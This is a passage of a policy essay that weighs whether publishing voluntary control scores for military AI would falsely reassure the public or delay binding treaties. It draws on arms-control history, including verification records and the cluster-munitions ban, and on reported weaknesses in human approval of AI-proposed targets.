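Critics fear that unverified scores would falsely reassure people and give governments an excuse to postpone binding rules. They can point to the Biological Weapons Convention, whose parties agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union submitted reports while running an enormous secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992. Talks on inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft agreement, and the parties still rely on reports that no inspectorate checks. Wan, Tefera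 and colleagues warn in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that the same could happen with military AI.

A score can give false reassurance even if nobody lies. On 28 February 2026, an American missile destroyed a school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing 168 people according to the authorities. Wan and colleagues, citing a Military Times investigation, write that the likely cause was old data in the Maven targeting system, which still listed the school as a military compound. If the operators believed the same old record, the CQS component for beliefs would have been perfect. According to *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), the United States and Israel formally let a person approve or veto every target their AI systems propose, but evidence from journalists and lawyers suggests that these checks do not work as intended. A published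 figure of 100% human approval could therefore be accurate and still mislead the public.

Küsters and Conradie also argue that Western limits based on meaningful human control make strategic sense only if other states make commitments that outsiders can verify. Otherwise, they write, the limits burden one side without the wider benefits that would justify them. This is a better argument against unilateral restraint than against disclosure, because forbidding an army's drones to attack without approval may slow them, while publishing a test method doesn't.

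Both sides can cite the Alva Myrdal Centre's finding on oversight, which Wan and colleagues explain in more detail. They sort 128 agreements into four levels: verification by an independent body, unverified self-reporting, consultation, and no oversight at all. Nearly 40% of the agreements have no oversight, the largest share of the four. One of their headings applies this figure to weapons, which would be a different count. Regularly publishing control scores would resemble unverified self-reporting, except that the reports would not concern any agreed obligation.

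Supporters say the finding shows that governments often accept rules nobody checks, so a lack of verification need not rule out voluntary exchange. The centre's data begin in 1817, when Britain and the United States agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes. That agreement has no inspectors and is still in force. But anyone on the shore could count the ships, whereas nobody can tell by looking at a drone whether it would obey an order to stop. The 40% figure also doesn't show that weak arrangements grow into strong ones. To show that, researchers would have to track individual agreements and count how many later gained inspections.

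Critics can reply that states often choose to leave oversight out, and Wan and colleagues call this a political choice. But the figure doesn't show that voluntary measures led states to make that choice, or that states broke unsupervised agreements more often than supervised ones. It also leaves out promises that never became agreements, which are the ones critics worry about most.

The centre's figures over time are more discouraging for supporters. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, although the Vienna Document's exchanges continued throughout. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues think that verification requires trust when both sides feel vulnerable. If they are right, habits of exchange may make an agreement easier to write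 once political conditions allow one, but cannot create those conditions.

Voluntary scores could contribute to the next delay in agreeing a treaty. In 2028, a government that prefers a non-binding framework could cite several years of good scores as proof that a treaty is unnecessary. The scores did not cause the present delay, since Russia refused to "negotiate" before any state had published one. States that want binding rules can proceed without the consent of governments that oppose them. Wan and colleagues recommend the method that produced the ban on cluster munitions, in which willing states moved negotiations outside the CCW, set a two-year deadline and allowed voting. They count 111 signatories, though the United States, Russia and China did not join, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons since.

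The danger of false reassurance depends on what states disclose. A published test method carries little risk because it doesn't describe how any particular drone performs, and a neighbour can check much of an incident alert within minutes. Aggregate scores are the most likely to mislead, because they look like evidence of compliance and outsiders can verify very little of them. States could publish these scores for a fixed period, say three years, after which each would have to admit observers to its tests or stop publishing. Incident alerts should have no time limit, because two states may need them most when they agree on nothing else.
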